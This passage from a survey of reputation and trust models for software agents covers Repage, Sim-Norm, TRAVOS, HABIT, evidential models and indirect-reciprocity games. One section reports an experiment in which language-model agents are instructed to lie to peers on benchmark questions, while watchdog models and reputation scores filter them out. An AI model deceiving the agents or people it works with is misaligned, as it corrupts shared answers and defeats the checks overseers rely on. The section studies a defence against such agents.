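- **Image.** The buyer believes that A is good.
- **Shared evaluation.** The buyer believes that X, Y and Z each think A is good. It knows exactly who holds this opinion and will probably adopt it if it respects them.
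- **Shared voice.** The buyer believes that X, Y and Z would each report, if asked, that people call A good. They may not think so themselves.
- **Reputation.** The buyer believes that most of the group would report that people call A good. It can no longer list who they are.

Reputation in this last sense is a circulating evaluation. *Exploiting Reputation in Distributed Virtual Environments* (Quattrociocchi and Conte, 2011) explains that a statement about an agent's reputation is true if the evaluation is widespread, even if the evaluation itself is wrong. For example, "A has a bad reputation" can be true when A is an excellent seller.

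This explains how an agent can pass on a reputation it does not believe. Suppose the buyer has had two good deliveries from A and then hears that A is a cheat. If it told a friend "A is a cheat", it would be lying. If it says "people call A a cheat", it claims only that the rumour exists, which is true even if the friend later finds A to be honest. The rumour also has no named author, so A has nobody to retaliate against. Giardini and colleagues add that agents share such news to look like members of the group, and may even repeat news they think is false for this reason.

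A rumour can therefore spread through a group in which most members do not believe it. If ten agents hear that A cheats and two believe it, only those two will repeat it as their own opinion, but all ten can repeat it as something they heard. Sabater and colleagues argue that information would soon stop circulating if agents transmitted only what they believed, and Giardini and colleagues cite a simulation in which this happened. But ten reports may all originate from one unhappy customer. A buyer that treats them as independent evidence will be far too confident, and the reports no longer contain the information needed to correct this mistake.

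Giardini and colleagues are not entirely consistent about whether a reputation has to be deserved. In their example, saying that John has a very good reputation as a dentist implies that he "actually possesses some skills". This cannot be true of every good reputation, because their theory also has to cover slander and empty praise. It would be safer to say that skill is one common cause of a good reputation.

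### How Repage stores an evaluation

Repage is a software module that lets an agent keep its image of a target separate from the target's reputation. It also keeps a target's performance as a seller separate from its performance as an informant, because an honest trader may be a poor judge of others.

An evaluation has five weights that add up to 1, one for each of the grades very bad, bad, neutral, good and very good. A sixth number gives the strength of the belief. The weights (0.75, 0.25, 0, 0, 0) describe a target that is mostly very bad. Sabater and colleagues chose this format because agents, like people, may describe others vaguely instead of giving a precise score such as "0.234 good". The weights resemble the grade probabilities in Jøsang and Haller's Dirichlet system, but Sabater and colleagues intended them as degrees to which a vague description applies.

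To combine several evaluations, Repage multiplies their weights grade by grade and rescales the products so that they add up to 1. An evaluation with a weight of 0.2 for every grade contains no information and leaves the others unchanged, whereas in a plain average it would change them. When sources agree, the combined evaluation puts more weight on the grades they favour. If strength is ignored and two sources both report (0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2), the weight for "good" rises from 0.4 to 0.62. This added confidence is justified if the sources have separate experience of the target, but not if they are repeating the same rumour.

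Another drawback of multiplication is that a single weight of zero rules out a grade, however many other sources support it. Repage avoids this by first moving each evaluation towards the uninformative one. The weaker the evaluation, the further it moves and the less it influences the result.

Sabater and colleagues illustrate the system with a buyer that knows nothing about a seller. An informant reports that its image of the seller is very good. The buyer has no opinion of the informant either and gives it a low default rating, so the report produces only a "candidate image" with almost even weights. Six other agents then give their opinions of the informant, three good and three bad. The buyer now has an image of the informant, but that image doesn't help it decide about the seller.

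The buyer therefore makes a small, low-risk purchase, which goes well. The candidate image becomes a full, positive image of the seller. Because this agrees with the original report, the buyer also raises its opinion of the informant. The report then carries more weight, which raises the buyer's opinion of the seller again. Repage stops this loop once the changes fall below a threshold, but one successful purchase still improves the seller's image both directly and by making the informant more credible.

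ReGreT, the older model whose direct-experience component appeared in the discussion of records, would give similar numbers here. The two systems differ in a second example, where the buyer makes a couple of successful purchases and then hears from four informants that the seller has a bad reputation. Repage stores the buyer's good image of the seller separately from the bad reputation. It does not lower the buyer's opinion of the informants, because they reported the reputation without claiming it was accurate. ReGreT combines other agents' opinions and the rumours they report into one figure, so the buyer can no longer distinguish the two.

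Keeping image and reputation apart is useful if the buyer has to predict other agents as well as the seller. It can keep buying from a seller it rates highly while expecting others to stay away, and it might ask for a discount. To decide on a purchase, though, it still needs one number. *Reputation-based decisions for logic-based cognitive agents* (Pinyol, Sabater-Mir and colleagues, 2012) treats the five weights as probabilities of different outcomes and leaves the designer to choose a function that combines image with reputation. Suppose the buyer's image of the seller gives a 0.9 probability of good quality and the seller's reputation gives 0.3. A plain average is 0.6, while giving image four times the weight of reputation yields 0.78, and the theory does not determine which the agent should use.

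### Norm followers and cheaters

Conte and Paolucci's group tested the theory in simulated societies. The earliest simulation, Sim-Norm, appears in *Normative Reputation and the Costs of Compliance* (Castelfranchi, Conte and Paolucci, 1998). Agents move around a 10 by 10 grid looking for food. They gain strength by eating, lose it by moving, attacking or being attacked, and can be attacked only while eating. Blind agents attack anyone when they have no better option. Strategic agents attack only those weaker than themselves. Norm followers recognise certain food as belonging to the agents nearest to it when it appeared, and do not attack an agent eating its own food.

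When everyone used the same strategy, norm followers did best. They were stronger on average, more equal and less violent.

| Strategy | Average strength | Deviation from the average | Attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blind | 4,287 | 1,443 | 9,235 |
| Strategic | 4,727 | 1,775 | 4,634 |
| Norm-following | 5,585 | 604 | 3,018 |

In mixed populations, norm followers did worse than strategic agents because they left the strategic agents alone, but the strategic agents did not do the same for them. Strategic agents are called "cheaters" in the later experiments. Hales (2002) rebuilt the simulation and found the same pattern, with an average strength of 5,384 for strategic agents and 2,800 for norm followers.

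Castelfranchi and colleagues next gave each norm follower an image of the other agents. It presumed that they were innocent, remembered those that broke the norm and stopped observing the norm towards them. Cheaters still did better, with an average strength of 5,973 compared with 3,764 for norm followers. Each norm follower had to identify each cheater from its own experience, often after the cheater had already harmed it.

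Finally, norm followers exchanged what they knew with neighbours they believed were also norm followers, so an agent that was attacked now warned those around it. This shifted part of the burden of keeping the norm onto the cheaters. Giardini and colleagues report that it brought the two groups roughly level, provided they were equal in number.

The result supports the claim that communication matters, but is weaker evidence for the distinction between image and reputation. Norm followers in Sim-Norm pass on their own lists of cheaters, and the agents that accept a list treat it as true. No agent repeats a rumour it does not believe, so the agents are exchanging what Sabater and colleagues later called images.

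The rules also favoured the norm followers. Only they could remember offenders and exchange warnings, while the cheaters could not warn one another or spread lies. The norm followers' better results are therefore not surprising. The finding that private memory alone did not give them this advantage is more informative.

### False praise and false blame

Conte and Paolucci later added errors to the simulation. Norm followers now kept a list of good agents as well as a list of cheaters. They could wrongly list a cheater as good if it had refrained from attacking for reasons of its own, and they sometimes miscopied information from one another. If two neighbours disagreed about an agent, the listener believed one of them at random.

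Squazzoni reports that undeserved praise helped cheaters considerably, while undeserved blame did much less harm to norm followers. Conte and Paolucci conclude that it is prudent to pass on bad news even when uncertain, but good news only when certain. They also found that silence did more damage than slander. Giardini and colleagues report that once falsely favourable evaluations spread, norm followers lost everything they had gained by communicating.

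This asymmetry depends on what is at stake in the simulated world. A norm follower that wrongly trusts a cheater leaves it alone and remains exposed to its attacks. One that wrongly suspects an honest agent loses little, since it can still find food without that agent. Similarly, a cautious buyer wrongly warned off seller A may only have to settle for seller B, which is almost as good, but a buyer that believes false praise for a thief can lose its money.

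The slandered seller, by contrast, can lose its whole business over a false rumour. The Sim-Norm agents do not depend on one another for trade, so the simulation leaves out most of this harm. If agents in a market repeated every uncertain accusation, sellers could also easily ruin their competitors. Conte and Paolucci's advice therefore seems reasonable for avoiding violence, but it would be risky in a marketplace.

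### Markets with and without rumours

Two later sets of simulations compare image with reputation more directly. In a market built on Repage, Quattrociocchi and Conte simulated 15 buyers and 100 sellers whose goods varied in quality from 1 to 100. Each turn, a buyer made one purchase and asked another buyer for one piece of information. Sellers left when their stock ran out and strangers replaced them, so buyers had to keep searching. Buyers could report only their own image of a seller in one condition, but could also report the seller's reputation in the other.

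The market with reputation and the market with image alone eventually reached the same quality, but the one with reputation reached it faster. Its buyers also came to answer "I don't know" less often. Reputation still gave better average quality until about 60% of informants lied. Above that share, it did worse than image alone because false information also spread faster.

These results fit the theory, but buyers in the second market had more information as well as a different kind, since an agent with no experience of a seller could still report a rumour. Quattrociocchi and Conte argue that having different kinds of information helps in its own right. To show this, they would need to compare markets in which equal numbers of reports circulate.

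SOCRATE, which Giardini and colleagues describe, simulates an industrial district. Leading firms sell the final product and buy from a layer of suppliers, which buy raw materials from a third layer. Each firm looks for suppliers of above-average quality. It can try a supplier itself or ask another firm in its own layer, but it cannot do both at once. The firms it asks may lie, because good suppliers are scarce and a firm may want to keep them for itself.

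In the image condition, each evaluation came with the name of the firm that gave it, so a firm that received a false report could retaliate. In the reputation condition, evaluations circulated without a source. For the same percentage of liars, product quality was higher in the reputation condition. When competition for good suppliers was harsher, the district as a whole also made higher profits in the reputation condition.

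SOCRATE comes closer to isolating the difference between believing an evaluation and merely repeating it, because firms can exchange evaluations in both conditions, but it isolates anonymity instead. The simulation also fixes the percentage of liars in advance, so it cannot test the obvious objection to anonymous rumours, which is that firms will lie more when nobody can hold them responsible. If removing names raised the share of liars from 20% to 70%, for example, the result might well be reversed.

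### How much the simulations prove

The theory's own supporters wrote the rules that agents follow in all these simulations. The results show some consequences of those rules, including ones that were hard to foresee, such as the failure of image alone to protect norm followers. They do not show that real agents follow similar rules. Squazzoni makes this criticism of the 2002 book, whose models he calls stark abstractions without reference to any particular empirical case. In his view, comparing one simulation with another cannot replace checking the assumptions about individual agents.

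Saam and Harrer (1999), like Hales, reran the early experiments under slightly changed conditions, in *Simulating Norms, Social Inequality, and Functional Change in Artificial Societies*. When outsiders can rebuild a model and get similar results, those results are less likely to come from a programming error. But the rebuilt model still has the same assumptions about how agents remember and talk.

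Squazzoni also questions the way Sim-Norm divides agents into good norm followers and bad cheaters. In real societies, a loyal group can use its norms to pursue harmful aims, and a disloyal member may benefit everyone else. His example is the person who exposed the American energy company Enron. Sharing warnings about cheaters protects norm followers in Sim-Norm, but a group can use the same mechanism to silence a whistleblower.

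He suggests testing the theory in experiments with people, or with both people and artificial agents. Participants could decide whether to lie, whom to tell and whether to repeat a story they doubt. Researchers could also test the theory using agents built on language models, which can gossip without a programmer writing a rule for each of these choices.

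## Reputation as information from third parties

Many researchers on software agents use "trust" for first-hand experience and "reputation" for what witnesses report, a usage that Pinyol and Sabater-Mir call questionable. Even if the wording is questionable, the distinction is useful because first-hand and second-hand evidence can be wrong in different ways, so an agent that combines them into one count loses information it needs.

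A buyer may have received few deliveries from a seller, but they show how the seller treats that buyer, judged by the buyer's own standards. The main source of error is chance, and more deliveries reduce it. *Agent-Based Trust and Reputation in the Context of Inaccurate Information Sources* (Teacy, 2006) identifies two further sources of error in reports from witnesses, the third parties who share their experience of the seller. A witness may have a different view of the seller, because the seller treats it differently or because it measures quality in another way. The witness may also have a reason to mislead the buyer, for instance if it competes with the seller. Neither error shrinks as the witness reports more deliveries, so even a thousand good deliveries to a favoured customer are weak evidence of how the seller treats a stranger.

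### Merging a report with the buyer's own record

Suppose the buyer has received four deliveries from a seller, and three were good. Its beta estimate is 4/6, or 0.67. A witness then reports 20 good deliveries out of 20. If the buyer counts these as its own, it has 23 good deliveries out of 24, and the estimate rises to 24/26, or 0.92. If it gives the report a weight of 0.3, the 20 deliveries count as 6, and the estimate is 10/12, or 0.83. In general, with r good and s bad deliveries of its own, r′ and s′ from the witness, and a weight w, the buyer's estimate is

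(r + wr′ + 1) / (r + s + w(r′ + s′) + 2).

The witness has to report both counts, because "all good" could describe one delivery or 20, and a single good delivery at full weight would raise the estimate only to 0.71. Teacy shows that the two counts are the most concise message that keeps everything relevant to the estimate, if the seller's success rate is fixed. A buyer that gives recent deliveries more weight would also need to know when each delivery took place.

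The weight of 0.3 was arbitrary, and it made a difference of 9 points.

### Learning how far to believe a witness

Teacy's model TRAVOS weights a witness's report by how accurate that witness's past reports were. To measure this, the buyer records each report it receives and what happened when it then dealt with the target.

1. It converts the report into a beta estimate, 21/22 or 0.95, and finds which of five equal ranges contains it. Here the range is 0.8 to 1.
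2. It looks up earlier occasions when this witness gave a report in the same range, about any seller, and the buyer went on to deal with that seller. Suppose there were ten, and nine turned out well.
3. It draws the beta curve for those ten outcomes and measures how much of the area lies between 0.8 and 1. The answer is 0.68, which TRAVOS treats as the probability that the report is accurate.
4. It moves the report towards the flat prior, keeping 0.68 of the original distance. The mean drops from 0.95 to 0.81, and the standard deviation rises from 0.04 to 0.12.
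5. It works out which counts would produce that mean and standard deviation, about 6.6 good deliveries and 0.8 bad ones, and adds them to its own. The new estimate is 0.79.

The result depends heavily on the witness's history.

| Outcomes after the witness's earlier reports in this range | Probability of accuracy | What "20 good, 0 bad" becomes | Buyer's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | 0.20 | 0.9 good, 0.3 bad | 0.68 |
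| 5 good, 5 bad | 0.01 | Almost nothing | 0.67 |
| 9 good, 1 bad | 0.68 | 6.6 good, 0.8 bad | 0.79 |
| 45 good, 5 bad | 0.96 | 17.6 good, 0.3 bad | 0.90 |

The adjusted report contains fractions of bad deliveries that nobody experienced, because step 4 pulls the mean towards one half. Step 4 also shrinks large counts the most, so a witness gains little by exaggerating its experience. If the witness with nine good outcomes out of ten had claimed 200 good deliveries instead of 20, the report would have counted as about 12 deliveries instead of 7.

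In Teacy's example, a buyer is considering a supplier of web content. Three witnesses report 15 good and 46 bad dealings, 4 good and 1 bad, and 3 good and 0 bad. Adding these reports at full weight gives an estimate of 0.32, which would lead the buyer to choose another supplier. But the first witness is a competitor of the supplier. When it gave similarly low reports in the past, 11 of the buyer's next 15 dealings went well, so TRAVOS calculates a 0.005 probability that its report is accurate. The adjusted reports give an estimate of 0.74, and the buyer chooses this supplier. Both estimates exclude the buyer's own three good dealings with the supplier, which would raise the second to 0.82.

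Teacy also ran simulations with 20 witnesses and 101 sellers, comparing TRAVOS with a version of the beta reputation system that discards reports far from the average. When half or all of the witnesses reported the opposite of what they knew, TRAVOS's average error was never larger than the beta system's, and it fell as the buyer gained experience with the witnesses. But when every witness did this, both systems did worse than a buyer that guessed 0.5 for every seller.

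A buyer also needs time to learn how reliable its witnesses are. When half the witnesses lied and the buyer had only ten past dealings to judge each one by, adding their reports could make its estimates worse than those based on its own experience alone. With 20 dealings the problem went away. TRAVOS therefore best suits a buyer that has been in the market for a while, because a newcomer, which most needs witnesses, has no history with any of them.

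An established buyer may not need to consult witnesses. In TRAVOS, a buyer does so only if its own record leaves too much doubt, for example if the probability that the seller's true rate of good deliveries lies within 0.2 of the buyer's estimate is below 95%. For the buyer with three good deliveries out of four, that probability is 72%, so it would consult them.

### Witnesses with different standards

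An honest witness can still disagree with the buyer. Teacy gives the example of a video service that two customers reach through different networks. The customer with the slow connection sees worse quality, but both will notice if the server keeps going offline, so each customer's report is partly useful to the other.

TRAVOS tolerates small disagreements because it treats two estimates in the same range as equal. Wider ranges would tolerate larger disagreements but would also let more bias through. When a disagreement is too large to tolerate, TRAVOS can only reduce the witness's influence. The competitor's low reports in the web-content example were informative, because good dealings usually followed them. A buyer that used those 15 outcomes to interpret the next low report would expect success with probability 12/17, or 0.71, whereas TRAVOS discards the report.

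*An Efficient and Versatile Approach to Trust and Reputation* (Teacy, Luck and colleagues, 2012) criticises TRAVOS and similar models for discounting witnesses whose reports could still be useful. For example, a witness that always gives one mark more than the buyer would may eventually lose all influence, although the buyer could subtract a mark. One remedy, used in POYRAZ, is for witnesses to describe each deal in factual terms so that the buyer can rate it by its own standards. But a witness may not want to reveal that much, and some judgements of quality are hard to turn into facts.

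The alternative is to learn how each witness's reports translate into the buyer's own experience. BLADE does this, as does its successor HABIT, which Teacy and Luck's group developed. In one version of HABIT, the buyer considers other sellers that both it and the witness have dealt with. It gives the most weight to those that received reports similar to the new seller's, and expects the new seller to treat it as they did. If the buyer usually gives five stars to sellers the witness gives three, it will expect five-star service from a new seller the witness gives three.

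Teacy and colleagues compared three versions of HABIT with BLADE, which they regarded as the state of the art, and with a baseline that ignored all evidence. Each simulated buyer had its own observations of up to 250 sellers and one witness's reports on the same sellers. It then predicted its gain from another seller that it knew only through the witness. The researchers typically repeated each experiment 300 to 2,000 times with new random sellers.

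- When the witness's reports were as informative as the buyer's own observations, every version of HABIT did at least as well as BLADE. With more evidence, HABIT pulled ahead, and at best it was twice as accurate, measured by average error.
- When half of the reported observations were random, BLADE did no better than the baseline. HABIT still improved on it, but needed more evidence than before.
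- When all of them were random, one version of HABIT could do worse than the baseline. It started with no scepticism about witnesses, so a report based on 148 supposed observations misled it until it had seen more sellers. A version that started out sceptical avoided this.

According to Teacy and colleagues, BLADE's weakness is that it looks for a link between the outcomes that the buyer and the witness see, when any given delivery is seen by the buyer or the witness, but not both. If a seller is erratic, the two will often see different outcomes even when the witness is completely accurate. HABIT compares success rates instead, so an accurate report that a seller is erratic counts in the witness's favour.

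The explanation is convincing, but the tests used buyers that shared dozens of sellers with the same witness. Few buyers share that many, and a buyer that shares only two or three cannot learn a translation from them. BLADE generally needed less data to reach its maximum accuracy, although that maximum was lower.

### Belief, disbelief and referrals

Unlike the buyer discussed so far, a buyer in a large open system may not know whom to ask and must first find witnesses. *An Evidential Model of Distributed Reputation Management* (Yu and Singh, 2002) covers both how to find witnesses and how to combine their reports.

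They also object to representing ignorance by a probability of one half, because an unknown agent then looks the same as one that fails half the time. In their model, an agent divides its opinion of a target into three parts that add up to 1: belief that it is trustworthy, belief that it is not, and uncommitted belief. The agent rates the quality of each interaction from 0 to 1 and keeps the last ten ratings. The share at or above an upper threshold becomes belief, the share at or below a lower threshold becomes disbelief, and the rest stays uncommitted. With the thresholds from their simulations, 0.5 and 0.1, a target with seven ratings of 0.5 or more, one of 0.1 or less and two in between gets a belief of 0.7, a disbelief of 0.1 and an uncommitted belief of 0.2.

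The buyer combines two witnesses' opinions with Dempster's rule, which comes from Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer's theory of evidence. The rule multiplies each part of one opinion by each part of the other. Suppose the first witness's opinion is the one above and the second's is 0.2 belief, 0.6 disbelief and 0.2 uncommitted.

| | Second: belief 0.2 | Second: disbelief 0.6 | Second: uncommitted 0.2 |
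| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First: belief 0.7 | 0.14 belief | 0.42 conflict | 0.14 belief |
| First: disbelief 0.1 | 0.02 conflict | 0.06 disbelief | 0.02 disbelief |
| First: uncommitted 0.2 | 0.04 belief | 0.12 disbelief | 0.04 uncommitted |

The product of one witness's uncommitted part and the other's belief or disbelief counts toward that belief or disbelief. The buyer discards the products that pair one witness's belief with the other's disbelief, which total 0.44, and divides the rest by the remaining 0.56. The combined opinion is 0.57 belief, 0.36 disbelief and 0.07 uncommitted. The buyer trusts the target if belief exceeds disbelief by at least a chosen margin. When witnesses agree, the rule makes the buyer more confident than either of them. For example, Yu and Singh combine beliefs of 0.8 and 0.9, with the remainder uncommitted in both cases, and get 0.98.

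The three parts do not fully solve the problem of ignorance. If a witness has fewer than ten ratings, the model divides by the number of ratings the witness has, so a single good delivery produces a belief of 1 with nothing uncommitted. Dempster's rule gives a combined belief of 1 whatever the other witnesses report, unless one of them is equally certain of the opposite. In that case, the rule gives no answer. A beta estimate based on that single delivery would be less extreme.

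The buyer finds witnesses by asking its neighbours, a small set of agents it has chosen to consult. A neighbour that has dealt with the target replies with its opinion, while any other neighbour may refer the buyer to another agent, which may refer it onwards. The buyer stops following a chain of referrals after six steps. It consults witnesses only about targets it has never dealt with, so the buyer with four deliveries would rely on its own record and never hear about the other 20.

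In simulations, an agent built up a good reputation and then answered only a quarter of the queries it could have answered. Its reputation, measured as belief minus disbelief among the agents that had it as a neighbour, soon fell, and it fell faster in a community of 20 than in one of 100. It hovered around −0.5 in the small community but returned to 0 in the large one, because other agents there stopped keeping it as a neighbour. A newcomer also scores 0, so the agent's score in the large community no longer showed that it had misbehaved.

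Yu and Singh give every witness's opinion the same weight. They acknowledge that their model does not fully protect against false ratings and depends on honest witnesses outnumbering the others.

### References that the target supplies

A search for witnesses can fail or take too long, especially for an agent that has just arrived. In the FIRE model, a buyer can use both "witness reputation", which it builds from reports it collects itself, and "certified reputation", for which the seller presents ratings from its past partners, much as a job applicant provides references. Huynh and colleagues introduced certified reputation so that a buyer with no history, no witnesses and no other connection to the seller would still have some evidence about it.

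A reference in FIRE is a rating of the target's performance on one aspect of its service. Huynh and colleagues contrast this with an endorsement, which shows only that another agent approves of the target. In their simulations, adding certified reputation made FIRE considerably more robust, and buyers that combined all of FIRE's sources chose better sellers than buyers that used only one or two.

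Certified reputation shifts the work of finding references from the buyer to the seller, which has a strong incentive to do it. But the seller also chooses which references to show. Seller B, with 48 good deliveries out of 60, could present only ten satisfied customers. A buyer that mistook these for B's complete record would estimate its success rate at 0.92, well above the 0.83 estimated for seller A, which discloses all ten of its deliveries. Digital signatures can prevent B from forging references but not from omitting them. The buyer can still safely conclude that B has made at least ten good deliveries, which is useful if it would otherwise know nothing about B.

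Pinyol and Sabater-Mir list FIRE among the models that assume witnesses are honest, although Huynh and colleagues say that open systems require robustness against lying.

### When witnesses share a source

Suppose five witnesses each report 20 good deliveries out of 20, but all five have read the same log. A buyer that counts these as 100 separate deliveries raises its estimate of the probability of a good delivery to 104/106, or 0.98. The apparent risk of a bad delivery falls from 8% after the first report to 2% after all five, although the last four reports add no information.

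Weighting witnesses by their track records does not help, because all five may have excellent records. TRAVOS assumes that witnesses' observations do not overlap, and HABIT and BLADE estimate each witness's reliability separately.

In Yu and Singh's model, an agent shares only the opinion it has formed from its own dealings, not one that includes other agents' reports, and the buyer ignores referrals to agents it has already reached. This prevents the same opinion from reaching the buyer by several routes, but it also rules out rumours, which spread information further.

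Teacy proposes brokers that pool reports from all the agents in an organisation. Each member periodically sends its broker only the outcomes it has observed since its last update, so the broker counts each outcome once. A buyer should then ask either the broker or individual members, but not both. This works if the buyer knows which agents report to which broker.

Exchanging full records would be the most reliable solution, since the buyer could then recognise a delivery that appeared in two of them. Teacy rejects this because it might require sending too much data. The pair of counts is sufficient only when records do not overlap, and it omits the details that would reveal an overlap.

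Reports about separate deliveries may not be independent, because the outcomes can share a cause. For example, five customers of a video service may all have good experiences because they use the same fast network. A buyer on a slower network should not treat their reports as five independent recommendations.

### Language-model agents that consult their peers

*Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies many of these methods in RAPS, a system in which language-model agents solve problems together. Each agent has a role, such as mathematician or programmer, and the system passes messages to agents whose roles match the content. The system uses reputation to decide which of the matching agents are reliable enough to receive them.

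After an agent receives a peer's output, a language model acting as the agent's "watchdog" records whether the output was acceptable or contained misbehaviour, such as a factual error. The agent keeps three beta ratings of each peer: one for its own observations of the peer, one for the peer's credibility as a witness, and an overall reputation that combines its own observations with testimony. The ratings count misbehaviour, so a low score is good. With the forgetting factor of 0.9 that Li and colleagues chose, two bad outputs in a row raise a new peer's score from 0.5 to 0.77, which is above the cut-off of 0.7, so the agent stops sending it work.

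An agent can also ask witnesses for their first-hand ratings of a peer. It accepts a report if it already trusts the witness or if the report passes a deviation test. The test divides the gap between the witness's estimate and the agent's own by their combined uncertainty. For the buyer with three good deliveries out of four and the witness with 20 out of 20, the gap is 0.29 and the result is 1.6. If the buyer had seen 30 good deliveries out of 40, the result would be 2.7. With a threshold of 2, the report would pass the test in the first case and fail it in the second.

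The agent then adds the accepted rating to its own at a fixed weight. With a weight of 0.3, the buyer's estimate would be 0.82, slightly below the earlier 0.83 because it includes the witness's two imaginary deliveries.

In TRAVOS, an agent judges a witness by comparing its past reports with what happened afterwards. In the method of Li and colleagues, the agent judges a witness by whether its reports agree with what the agent already believes. This second test works sooner because the agent does not have to wait for outcomes. But it counts against a witness that is the first to notice a change in a peer's behaviour, so the agent may reject a correct report when its own opinion is out of date.

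Li and colleagues tested RAPS on 153 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge and reasoning, and instructed some of the agents to lie.

| Honest and lying agents | Correct without reputation | Correct with reputation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 honest, 0 lying | 86.9% | 88.2% |
| 4 honest, 1 lying | 83.7% | 87.6% |
| 3 honest, 2 lying | 69.3% | 84.3% |
| 2 honest, 3 lying | 33.3% | 83.0% |
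| 5 honest, 5 lying | 53.6% | 86.3% |

With no liars, reputation raised accuracy by 1.3 points, or two questions, and by less than a point on tests of school mathematics and programming. With three liars among five agents, it raised accuracy by 50 points.

It is unclear how much of this gain came from witnesses. The comparison removes the entire reputation layer, including the watchdogs, and a watchdog that recognises wrong answers could account for most of the gain. Consulting witnesses is optional in RAPS, and the published pseudocode updates reputations from the watchdog's checks alone. To measure what the witnesses add, Li and colleagues would need to run the system with watchdogs but no witnesses. They would also need liars that misreport their peers' reputations, because the liars in this experiment were told to mislead other agents about the questions.

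## Reputation as a public label in games of indirect reciprocity

The methods for weighing witnesses' reports are mostly designed to predict a seller's conduct, which they take as given. Game theorists instead use third-party information to explain why a seller would behave well. Two players who meet repeatedly have a reason to treat each other well, because each can respond in kind. In a large market most pairs meet only once, so the reward for good conduct has to come from other players.

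In games of indirect reciprocity, players help those who have helped others. Strangers can only reward a player if they know something about it, so game theorists give each player a label, such as "good" or "bad", and define reputation as that label. A fixed rule updates the label after the player acts, and later partners read it before deciding how to treat the player.

### The donation game and image scoring

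The standard model is the donation game. In each round, two players meet at random, one as the donor and the other as the recipient. The donor can help at a cost c to itself, which gives the recipient a larger benefit b. If the donor refuses, both get nothing. With b = 3 and c = 1, two players who help each other once each have a net gain of 2, but in any single round the donor does better by refusing.

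*Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) gives every player an image score that starts at 0, rises by 1 when the player helps and falls by 1 when it refuses. A player's strategy is a number k, and the player helps anyone whose score is at least k. The image score is unrelated to what Conte and Paolucci call image, which is one agent's own belief about another.

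In one simulation, 100 players had strategies ranging from k = −5, which helps everyone, to k = 6, which helps no one. Each generation had 125 meetings, so the average player took part in only 2.5 and almost never met the same partner twice. Players then left offspring in proportion to their payoffs. With a benefit ten times the cost, the strategy k = 0 had replaced all the others by generation 166. This strategy helps newcomers and anyone else whose score is not negative.

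Cooperation depended on donors reading the recipient's score. In simulations where players looked only at their own scores, donors helped less than 0.1% of the time.

### How often donors need to know the label

Nowak and Sigmund also analysed a simpler version with two labels. A player is labelled good if it helped the last time it was a donor, and bad if it refused. A "discriminator" helps unless it knows that the recipient's label is bad, and it knows the label with probability q. Suppose a donor is considering whether to refuse, and every other player is a discriminator.

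1. Refusing saves the donor c.
2. Its label will then be bad until its next turn as donor. Since a player is equally likely to be donor or recipient in each round, it will on average be a recipient once before that turn.
3. On that occasion, the other player knows the bad label with probability q and withholds the benefit b. The expected loss is qb.

Helping therefore pays only if qb > c, or

q > c/b.

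With b = 3 and c = 1, donors have to know the labels of more than a third of the players they meet. Nowak and Sigmund compare this condition to Hamilton's rule in biology, under which helping a relative can evolve if relatedness exceeds c/b. Here, the share of players whose labels donors know takes the place of relatedness.

The game also has to last long enough for a bad label to matter. The average number of rounds must exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c). With the same values of b and c, this threshold is 2 rounds if donors always know the label, 5 if they know it half the time, and 11 if they know it 40% of the time.

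A bad label does no harm when the donor helps everybody. If only a share x of the players discriminate, the expected loss from refusing to help falls to qxb, so in a long game helping is worthwhile only if x exceeds c/(qb). This threshold is a third of the players when q = 1 and two thirds when q = 0.5. This explains why cooperation did not last in simulations with mutation. As long as there are no defectors, players who help everyone do as well as discriminators, and their share can grow by chance. Once too few discriminators remain, defectors take over, until discriminators displace them and the cycle starts again.

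The probability q covers two gaps in information. Nobody may have seen what the recipient did, or somebody may have seen it but the donor never learned the resulting label. Kim and Murase (2025) treat the two separately in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*. The distinction matters to a designer because more witnesses would close the first gap, but closing the second would require better communication.

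### The cost of refusing a defector

Image scoring is flawed because a player can do better by helping a defector than by refusing. Suppose helping gives the recipient b = 3 and takes c = 1 from the helper, and everyone knows everyone's label. Player X meets player D, who has a bad label because it refused to help last time. If X helps D, it loses 1 and keeps its good label. If X refuses, it saves 1 but gets a bad label, which lowers its payoff by 3 on average.

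The same calculation applies to every recipient, because image scoring ignores the recipient's label. X should help everybody, including defectors, if q is above c/b, and nobody if q is below it. Either way, X has no reason to discriminate, even though the prospect of meeting discriminators makes helping worthwhile.

Mistakes make this worse. If X means to help but fails, X gets a bad label, so Y refuses to help X. That refusal gives Y a bad label too, so Z refuses to help Y, and so on, even though everyone after X followed the strategy correctly.

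One repair is to forgive some refusals. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, discuss a rule called Generous Scoring, under which a donor who refuses still gets a good label with probability 1 − c/b if there are no errors. With b = 3 and c = 1, the rule forgives two refusals in three. A refusal then saves the donor 1 but has a one-in-three chance of losing them 3, so helping and refusing have the same expected payoff. Discriminating no longer lowers X's payoff, but it doesn't raise it either, so other strategies can still spread by chance.

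### Standing and the leading eight

The more common fix is to take the recipient's label into account. The idea goes back to the economist Robert Sugden's 1986 concept of "standing", in which refusing to help is wrong only if the recipient was in good standing. The Simple Standing rule assigns the donor's new label as follows.

| What the donor does | Recipient's label is good | Recipient's label is bad |
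| --- | --- | --- |
| Helps | Good | Good |
| Refuses | Bad | Good |

Players who follow Simple Standing help good recipients and refuse bad ones. X can now refuse D, save 1 and keep its good label. X would still lose that label, worth 3, by refusing a good recipient, so it has a reason both to refuse bad recipients and to help good ones.

Ohtsuki and Iwasa looked for every rule of this sort that works, letting the new label depend on the donor's action, the recipient's label and the donor's own previous label. These have eight combinations, which gives 256 possible rules for assigning labels. A player decides whether to help based on its own label and the recipient's, which gives four situations and 16 ways of acting. Among the 4,096 pairs of a rule and a way of acting, they identified eight, known as the "leading eight", that produce almost full cooperation when errors are rare and that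 no rare alternative way of acting can invade.

Glynatsi and colleagues summarise what the eight have in common. Good players help one another and keep their good labels. A player that refuses a good recipient gets a bad label. A good player can refuse a bad one without losing its label, and a bad player can recover by helping a good one. The eight differ in how they judge help given to a bad player and encounters between two bad players. Stern Judging, for example, changes one entry in the table so that a donor that helps a bad recipient gets a bad label.

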